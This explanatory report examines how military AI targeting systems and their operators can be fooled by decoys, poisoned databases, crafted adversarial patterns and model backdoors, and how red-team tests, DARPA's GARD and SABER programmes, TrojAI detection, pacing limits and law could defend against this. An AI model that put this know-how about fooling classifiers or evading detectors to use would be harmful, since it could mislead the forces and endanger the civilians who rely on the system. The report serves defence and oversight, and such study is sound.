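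Suppose a unit of 60 reviewers adds 50 tests to the 1,000 recommendations it reviews each day. At 20 minutes each, the tests take about 17 of the unit's 480 daily reviewing hours, or 3.5 per cent. Each reviewer sees about 25 tests a month. If a reviewer catches 20 of them, the true catch rate could be roughly 64 to 96 per cent. The tests would therefore reveal a decline in the whole unit much sooner than in one person.

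Operators might also start to dismiss strange but real alerts as tests. An opponent could encourage this by learning what the tests look like and imitating them. Nobody has published a trial of the method on military targeting, so trials could sensibly start with recorded footage or the review of surveillance video, where approving an alert cannot lead to weapons fire.

### DARPA's search for provable protection

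The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, is trying to build protection into the display. In 2023 it announced Intrinsic Cognitive Security, a programme to protect users of mixed-reality headsets, which lay computer graphics over the wearer's view of the real world. DARPA (2023) says an opponent might flood such a headset with information, clutter its display with real objects, or trigger confusing false alarms.

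The programme relies on formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving properties of a system. Engineers already use them to prove, for instance, that a program can never enter a forbidden state. DARPA wants to add models of human perception and attention so a proof could also cover the wearer. Such a proof might guarantee that a soldier will notice a marked vehicle within five seconds at least 95 per cent of the time, provided the display never shows more than ten markers.

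Such a proof is only as reliable as its model of the soldier, and people are hard to model. Dirksen, Kumaran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Object Attention in Mobile AR for Intrinsic Cognitive Security*, tried to predict which objects headset users would later remember, so that a display could highlight an object they were likely to overlook. They used 1,152 answers from four earlier studies, and their model explained about a quarter of the variation. In the hardest study, no method they compared was right more than 65 per cent of the time. The proof would also not apply if an opponent did something its model leaves out.

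DARPA planned the programme to last 36 months, with one phase to develop the guarantees and another to test them in prototypes. Military Aerospace's *Researchers pick three for cyber security protection for mixed reality systems* names three contractors, including the research institute SRI International. Virginia Tech (2025), a member of SRI's team, reports that the team has $8.1 million. George Washington University's *Enhancing the Security of Mixed Reality Technologies* describes another project in the programme, which has $9 million over three years.

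The published work is at an early stage. *CAESAR* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a DARPA-funded test system in which teams wearing headsets rescue virtual hostages while the researchers interfere with the display. The system can carry out several kinds of attack but cannot yet detect or counter them. In the first study, 22 people played through five floors, four of which had display delays of 9 to 62 milliseconds. Players behaved differently on the floors with delays, but their trust in the system stayed about the same or rose slightly. If this finding is right, asking operators whether they trust a system would be a poor way to discover an attack.

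However, the order of the floors makes the result uncertain. Everyone began with the floor that had no delay, and the three delays with significantly faster first rescues and higher trust were on the last three floors, so practice could have produced the same pattern. Zhu and colleagues doubt that practice explains everything, but they plan to consider a random order in future studies. DARPA has not published a guarantee that has protected users against a live opponent.

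### Why less automation bias can mean more aversion

Several of these measures could make operators reject more bad advice by making them reject more advice overall, without making them better at telling a launcher from a decoy. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as the civilians did, and the two groups ignored correct advice at about the same rate, though the measure of how often they ignored correct advice was weak.

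*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 cases, from 27 participants, in which the participant's first answer differed from the AI's. For each extra point of confidence in that first answer, on a five-point scale, the odds of switching to the AI's answer were 42 per cent lower, after allowing for whether the AI was right. Training that makes operators more confident could therefore lead them to reject good advice as well as bad.

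The table gives an invented example of a unit that receives 900 correct recommendations and 100 false ones.

| Unit | Correct recommendations approved | False recommendations approved | Right decisions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 855 | 40 | 915 |
| After general warnings to be sceptical | 720 | 20 | 800 |
| After gaining evidence that exposes decoys | 855 | 20 | 935 |

The warnings and the new evidence each halved the number of false targets the unit approved, but the warnings also made the unit reject 135 more real targets. A test that counted only approved false targets would score the two equally.

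Scepticism becomes more worthwhile when an opponent adds false targets. With 900 false recommendations instead of 100, the sceptical unit decides correctly 80 per cent of the time and the unchanged unit 78 per cent. Scepticism improves results above 675 false recommendations if approving a false target is as bad as rejecting a real one. If approving a false target is ten times worse, because it may be an inhabited house, scepticism improves results above about 68. The unit with better evidence does best in every case.

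A good measure of success must therefore count both errors, accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) does this by comparing people's answers before and after they see the advice. It counts how many of the people who were right at first kept their answer after receiving wrong advice, and how many of those who were wrong at first changed theirs after receiving correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) likewise defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

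This method cannot measure reliance when the person and the machine give the same first answer, as they do when a decoy fools both. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes an alternative measure, which is whether people make better final decisions with AI than alone. That captures shared mistakes, but a unit that approves everything a good model recommends can still get an excellent overall score in peacetime. Testers would need to report wrongly approved and wrongly rejected targets separately, once in ordinary conditions and once with decoys that operators have never seen.

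## What can system designers, commanders and rules do?

Operators can examine only the evidence a system has kept, in the time their commander allows. Engineers decide what the system keeps long before a war, while commanders can change the pace of work during it. Laws and military directives could require both to plan for deception, but the most detailed ones cover weapons but not software that only recommends targets.

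### Designing systems that are harder to deceive

An operator who doubts that a truck under trees is a launcher needs to know where each piece of evidence came from and when. Engineers need the same information after a deception. Suppose they learn in June that an opponent has been sending false ship positions to a commercial data supplier since March. If the system recorded its sources, they can list every recommendation that used this supplier's data and warn the people who acted on those recommendations. If it didn't, they have to doubt every recommendation the system has made since March.

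The Pentagon requires similar records when developers use AI to write or test software. Under guidance that took effect in September 2026, they must record the models, versions and significant datasets they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The rule doesn't cover the intelligence that a finished targeting system consults, such as the outdated database entry for the school in Minab.

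Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend keeping the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers, along with logs of its work. An investigator could then see, for example, that the model changed its conclusion about a ship's cargo after opening a particular web page. But the written reasoning may not match how the model actually reached its answer, so they suggest that procurement rules require faithful reasoning and make suppliers declare where they cannot interpret a model.

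Designers can also combine different kinds of sensors so that no single trick will fool them all. Two drones with the same kind of camera may both mistake painted plywood for a launcher. Adding radar forces the opponent to fit a reflector, and adding a heat sensor forces them to fit a heater. If the system also stores a month of images, they have to keep moving the decoy as a real crew would move its vehicle. NDTV reports that the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine expects AI to corroborate information by comparing data from several platforms, but this does little to expose a decoy if all the platforms carry the same kind of sensor.

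Engineers can have the software flag objects that look unlike anything in its training data. In the earlier example, a launcher and a crude plywood copy both scored 0.94, although the launcher's match values were 5, 2 and 1 and the copy's only 2, −1 and −2. One simple test uses these values instead of the score. It raises *e* to the power of each value, adds the results and takes the natural logarithm of the total, which gives 5.07 for the launcher and 2.07 for the copy. If the software withholds its label from anything below 3, the operator sees "unrecognised object" instead of "rocket launcher, 0.94".

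Real launchers can also get low values, for instance in fog or when a barn hides half the vehicle. Suppose the test is run on 100 crude copies and 100 real launchers, and sets aside 60 copies and five launchers for closer study. The other 40 copies still get through. A copy that matches the label as well as a real launcher does would pass as often as a real one.

Unfamiliar surroundings cause errors too. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) give the example of software that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. A model trained on pictures of Houston might not work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. They recommend testing systems under different conditions and telling users where the results are poor.

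Finally, the software needs a safe fallback for cases it cannot handle. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires a weapon to stop or ask the operator for more input if it cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. Targeting software could similarly hold back a recommendation and ask for a second source. But this gives people more work, so an opponent could fill their queue by feeding the software unusual but meaningless data. Designers and commanders need to agree beforehand how many requests the staff can handle and what will happen to the rest.

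### GARD, TrojAI and SABER

In 2019 the US defence research agency DARPA announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), a programme to study defences against inputs crafted to make a model err. GARD helped lay the groundwork for protecting models against deliberate attack. Its researchers released public tools, including a test platform called Armory, for running attacks against proposed defences and comparing the results. Common tests matter because a defence can look strong against old attacks but fail against an attacker who knows how it works. In 2024 DARPA passed some of GARD's results to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office.

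The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started TrojAI in 2019 to find backdoors in finished models. Some of the resulting detectors look for traces of tampering in a model's internal numbers, while others work backwards to find the pattern that would trigger the backdoor. A buyer can use such methods to screen a model from an outside supplier, but a clean result does not prove the model is safe, because a detector may miss an unfamiliar kind of backdoor.

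DARPA has since started SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), which aims to build a red team that attacks military AI systems in realistic conditions. Laboratory tests and scans of a model's internal numbers cannot reproduce those conditions.

These programmes mainly concern the AI system. A model that resists every crafted input and contains no backdoor could still label a well-made plywood decoy as a real launcher, and the operator would then have to catch the error.

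### Testing the whole unit

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommended in 2025 that commanders treat a decision-support system and its users as a single system. It also recommended certifying units regularly, not just once when they receive the software. A certification test could include a red team that tries to make the unit attack the wrong targets.

The unit would work with its usual staff at its usual pace. The red team would put out decoys, plant a few false entries in a copy of the database, and send a burst of harmless objects when the staff were busiest. Examiners would count the false targets that the unit approved and the real ones that it missed. They could also repeat some scenes with different operators and the software's labels switched off, to measure how much the software added to the deception.

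Such a test needs many false targets. If a unit approves eight of 40, its true error rate could be from about 10 to 35 per cent, so an examiner could not tell from one such exercise whether a new display had cut errors from 25 per cent to 15. The red team must also be free to change its methods between tests, because a unit that has learned to recognise last year's inflatable launchers may not recognise new decoys.

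The US government has begun to pay for parts of this, though not specifically for tests of whole units. The White House memorandum of June 2026 ordered a plan for computing resources that should include an AI test range, and gave officials 120 days to submit standard testing methods. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for its operational testing office by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). A draft Senate bill would make that office responsible for ensuring that systems work against adaptive adversaries.

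### Limiting the pace

Commanders can limit recommendations to the number that people can properly check. The 20 reviewers in the earlier example could properly check 1,000 recommendations a day, but not 2,000. A commander could set a daily limit of 1,400 and order that any recommendations above it wait or lapse, so that a flood of decoys could not lead to automatic approval.

An opponent who discovers the limit could try to hide real launchers in the excess. The commander therefore needs different limits for different risks. Shooting down an unarmed drone over open sea by mistake wastes a missile, so a quick check may be enough, but a strike on a suspected launcher beside houses should wait for a full check. When a missile is incoming, there is no time for either. CSET similarly recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which a unit may use a system, and prepare to change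 the software's settings as conditions and their tolerance for risk change.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend that operators carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting cycle. If that meant three 20-minute reviews per target, 1,000 targets a day would take 1,000 hours of work, but the 20 reviewers have only 480 hours a day between them. If an army adopted the rule without adding staff or reducing the number of targets, its reviewers would probably click quickly through all three reviews instead of doing one slow check as before.

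### Suspending the system and working without it

Someone close to the operators should have the authority to suspend a system, because they may see signs of deception before headquarters does. Clear triggers for suspension would help. For example, if a unit usually finds that two of every 100 destroyed targets were decoys, and then finds eight in the latest 100, it has good reason to stop relying on that kind of recommendation until someone has investigated. If nothing had changed, the chance of finding eight or more would be only about one in 1,000.

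But an opponent who wants the software switched off could leave a few obvious decoys for the unit to find. Suspending only one function in one area limits this danger. For instance, the unit might stop using the "rocket launcher" label in a single valley but keep using the software to track aircraft.

When only part of a system is suspended, that must be obvious to everyone involved. In the second Patriot shootdown of 2003, an officer brought the launchers to ready without realizing the system was still in automatic mode. A display showing "automatic: will fire when ready" beside the launcher controls might have prevented it.

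Commanders also have some choice over how much autonomy to use. Just Security describes Anduril's Altius drone, which can carry out an entire mission with a person only supervising. The operator still makes the final decision to attack, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. A force could decide in advance to go back to having an operator approve each attack when it suspects deception, if its radio links still work.

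Suspension is a realistic option only if people can do the work without the software. A unit could spend one shift a month finding targets in raw footage, then compare its results with the software's. This would maintain skills and help commanders estimate, before a battle, how far the pace would fall without AI, for example to 100 sites a day. Liang reports that the Senate's draft defence bill for fiscal 2027 would require the Pentagon to assess how AI affects the retention of essential military skills.

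### Reporting suspected deception

When many units use the same model, a decoy that fools one unit may fool the others the next day. A report of the error therefore needs to reach the other units and the engineers quickly, even if nobody is sure the enemy caused it. The report should include the sensor data, the software version and what the operator saw, because engineers can't reproduce an error from the words "false launcher" alone.

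CSET proposes giving each unit a Responsible AI officer who would record flaws and user errors, much as the armed services already record accidents. The Senate bill would create a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The House Armed Services Committee version includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The near miss with the Chinese cargo ship would clearly belong in such records, because an error caught at the last minute leaves no wreckage to investigate.

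People will report fewer errors if reporting one can end their career. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want one named person in the chain of command to be accountable for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets, which would make it harder to blame the software. But if that person has no power to slow the work or demand another source, the main effect of the rule is to determine who gets blamed, and it gives that person a reason to keep quiet about an error that nobody else has noticed.

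The table compares the main recommendations with the closest official steps.

| Recommendation | Made by | Closest official step in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Assess and harden AI models | Rosen and Anderson-Samways | Congress has required a standard assessment framework |
| Train users in the system's limits | CSET, Rosen and Anderson-Samways | The June memorandum ordered an AI curriculum |
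| Record incidents | CSET | Provisions in both draft defence bills for 2027 |
| Test operators before they qualify | CSET | None in the June memorandum |
| Put a Responsible AI officer in units | CSET | None in the June memorandum |
| Extend Directive 3000.09 to decision support | Rosen and Anderson-Samways | The memorandum ordered an update but did not mention decision support |

Of these steps, Congress has so far written only the assessment framework into law, in the defence act for fiscal 2026, which LawAI summarises. The memorandum's orders bind the agencies, but an order for a curriculum is not evidence that any operator has taken it. The 2027 defence bill was still unfinished in early October, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

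### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The directive sets fairly strict rules on enemy interference for the weapons it covers. A weapon must work as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", and any AI in it must withstand spoofing and adversarial attacks. Training must teach operators how enemy action may change what the system can do. Before a weapon is fielded, officials must verify that someone will monitor changes in the data and surroundings that could cause failures.

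They must also verify that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Fast reprogramming would help an army train its classifier to recognise a new decoy. It could also speed up data poisoning if hurried engineers accept the opponent's decoys as confirmed examples of real launchers.

Senior officials must approve autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. They must approve a modified weapon again if the expected enemy countermeasures have changed substantially. But weapons that attack only what an operator has selected are exempt from this review, as are supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or saturation attacks. Patriot's automatic mode would probably qualify for the second exemption. Exempt systems must still meet the directive's design and testing rules, but senior officials don't have to review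 them again when enemy countermeasures change.

The directive aims to minimise "unintended engagements", which it defines as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. Deception makes this definition hard to apply. An operator who approves a strike on a house because false evidence shows a launcher there intends to hit that building, but not a family home. The strike may still count as unintended because the definition also covers unacceptable collateral damage. A strike on a plywood decoy in an empty field is what the opponent wanted, but it is harder to bring under the definition.

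The greater problem is that the directive seems to leave out separate software such as Maven. The directive's testing rules apply if a missile launcher's own computer labels the truck, but apparently not if Maven sends the same label to the same operator. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain from detection to attack as a weapon system. That would remove this difference, but it would also bring much ordinary software under weapons rules. The Pentagon would have to decide whether a weather forecast or a shipping database belonged to the chain.

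The White House memorandum is broader, requiring all AI used for national security to be reliable, robust and controllable. It also tells agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or secretly modify a system that troops depend on. A decoy makes the software give the wrong answer without doing any of these things to it. Protection against decoys therefore depends on how testers interpret "robustness", which the memorandum defines as maintaining performance in a variety of circumstances, including unexpected ones.

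The memorandum's deadline for updating the directive passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon appears not to have published a new version. The Senate bill would write the senior review into law. It would also require ways to intervene in or stop an engagement, and records of the data and logic used to select targets.

In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, warned that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause friendly fire or civilian deaths. An allied government might then restrict American forces' use of its bases or airspace. One mistaken strike in such a country could therefore be worth more to an adversary than hundreds of wasted missiles. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this danger, including in targeting recommendations from decision-support systems.

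### International texts

The law of armed conflict already applies to decisions made with AI. Anyone who plans an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, whether a scout or software suggested it. But what is "feasible" depends on the circumstances, and the law sets no minimum time for checking a target or maximum number of targets per reviewer.

The 2023 US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy directly addresses over-reliance. It asks states to train people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its limits, make judgments that fit the context and reduce the risk of automation bias. It covers military AI in general, including decision support, but it is not legally binding and does not say how a state should show that its training works.

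A United Nations expert group in Geneva has spent years on a text about lethal autonomous weapons. Its draft referred to automation bias, according to *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025). On 4 September 2026 the group adopted its final report by consensus. A United Nations transcript records agreement on elements of a possible instrument "without prejudging its nature", so states had not agreed on whether the result should be a treaty. In March, ThePrint had described the text under discussion as non-binding.

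The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states that were ready to start negotiations based on the text. A review conference in November 2026 was to decide whether to start them. Even a binding treaty might not cover software such as Maven, because the group working on the text was asked to deal with weapons that select and attack targets themselves.

States also disagree about what to require of people. In September 2025, 42 of them called for meaningful human control, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. NATO's principles refer instead to "appropriate levels of judgment and care". This wording is less demanding, but the principles cover all defence AI, so it can apply to a ranked list of targets as well as to a weapon.

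### Lawful ruses and perfidy

International law gives defenders little protection against deception, because most deception in war is legal. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, expressly permits ruses such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. These ruses are legal whether they deceive a person or a classifier. For example, an opponent may legally build a plywood launcher, add a heater to fool a thermal camera and broadcast false radio traffic about it.

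Perfidy, by contrast, means making an enemy believe that the law requires them to protect someone or something, with the intention of betraying that belief. The protocol forbids killing, injuring or capturing people this way. Soldiers who pretend to surrender and then open fire commit perfidy. So would a crew that put a red cross on a rocket launcher, waited for the other side's software to label the launcher an ambulance, and then killed soldiers who had held their fire. Misusing the red cross in this way would be illegal even if nobody died.

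Crafted inputs create a harder case. Suppose a crew paints a launcher with a pattern that means nothing to people but makes the enemy's classifier return "ambulance". The crew has not displayed a red cross, and if the software then drops the vehicle from its list, no person forms a belief about it. The better argument is that the crew still betrayed the enemy's trust, because the enemy relied on its software to recognise protected vehicles and the crew exploited that reliance in order to kill. One could argue instead that no trust was betrayed because no person was deceived. The protocol's drafters did not have classifiers in mind, and the question remains open.

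Deception can also cause an enemy to kill civilians. In *Symposium on Cyber, International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, the former US Army lawyer Gary Corn asks who is responsible if false signals draw fire onto a place where civilians live. He compares this with the Allies dropping dummy parachutists across inhabited parts of Normandy in 1944 to draw German troops away from the beaches.

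Corn cites the Oslo Manual, a set of rules on the law of armed conflict. Under the manual, a person who seizes control of an enemy weapon is responsible for its use, to the degree and for as long as they control it. An intruder who takes over a missile and steers it into a hospital is plainly responsible. Someone who only corrupts the enemy's information does not control the missile in the same way, and Corn considers it much harder to hold them responsible for the attack. Under the manual, they may still share responsibility if the harm to civilians was foreseeable, as it would be if they put a decoy launcher in a school playground.

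Corn also warns against shifting too much blame to the deceiver. If the deceiver answered for every misdirected strike, the attacker would have less reason to verify targets. He leaves open how much an army must do to ensure its data and targeting software are reliable, now that attacks on AI are a known problem. A court that took this duty seriously might ask whether an army had tested its operators against decoys before relying on their approval.

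### The dispute over speed

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum to speed up the Pentagon's adoption of AI. According to Liang, he also told the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The April targeting doctrine goes further. According to NDTV, it says the speed of future war and adversaries' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems.

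Commanders have strong military reasons to act quickly. A mobile launcher can drive away while an analyst waits for a second photograph, and a drone can reach a base within minutes of detection. If one side takes an hour to make a decision that the other makes in five minutes, its target may be gone by the time it decides. Hegseth applied similar reasoning to drone defences in a September memorandum, where he told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. He also called for legal reviews of such weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information.

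However, delivering new tools quickly is different from making each decision quickly. Fast delivery can protect against deception, for example by getting a model that recognises a new decoy to every unit within a week. Faster decisions usually help the deceiver, because they leave less time to inspect a decoy. The Pentagon could therefore speed up software updates without shortening target reviews. The April doctrine itself warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight.

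An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on security, argues that armed forces cannot both keep their present form of oversight and work at machine speed. It cites an average of one strike every 86 seconds in the Iran war, though that figure does not show how long anyone spent on each target. The article recommends that allied governments agree now on which judgments must remain human. One is whether to carry out a lawful strike that would wreck ceasefire talks, which it says no algorithm can resolve.

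The article also proposes using AI as a live red team that challenges each targeting recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. It could do this within seconds and would not get tired. But like any second model, it would be a weak check on deception if it used the same images and database as the first. The article acknowledges that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saves, and that software can narrow a commander's options before the commander sees them. It treats these as problems for designers to solve, but reports no trial showing that designers can solve them.

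Kahn writes that a human in the loop can create "a false sense of security", and that adding one can even increase the risk of accidents. Her example is the launch of F/A-18 jets from aircraft carriers. Pilots keep their hands off the control stick during launch because the flight computer sets the correct angle more reliably than they can. They remain responsible for the aircraft and watch the launch closely, but steering would make a crash more likely.

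The example shows that human control is not always safer, but a catapult launch differs from targeting because it follows physical laws that engineers can measure, and nobody is trying to fool the computer. Probasco and colleagues similarly advise more caution about predictions of human behaviour than about predictions of a missile's path. An enemy who studies a targeting system can change the conditions that made it reliable. A person may then notice something the system's designers never anticipated, such as the missing wheel tracks beside a decoy.

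Kahn wants armed forces to design systems, training and organisations around how people actually behave, and does not propose removing people. She points out that armed forces have more control over their users than most companies do. A rule based on this approach could keep the approval button disabled until an operator reviewing a launcher has a dated second source and has had enough time to look at it. If a rule required only a person's approval, an operator who clicked to approve the plywood truck would still have complied with it.
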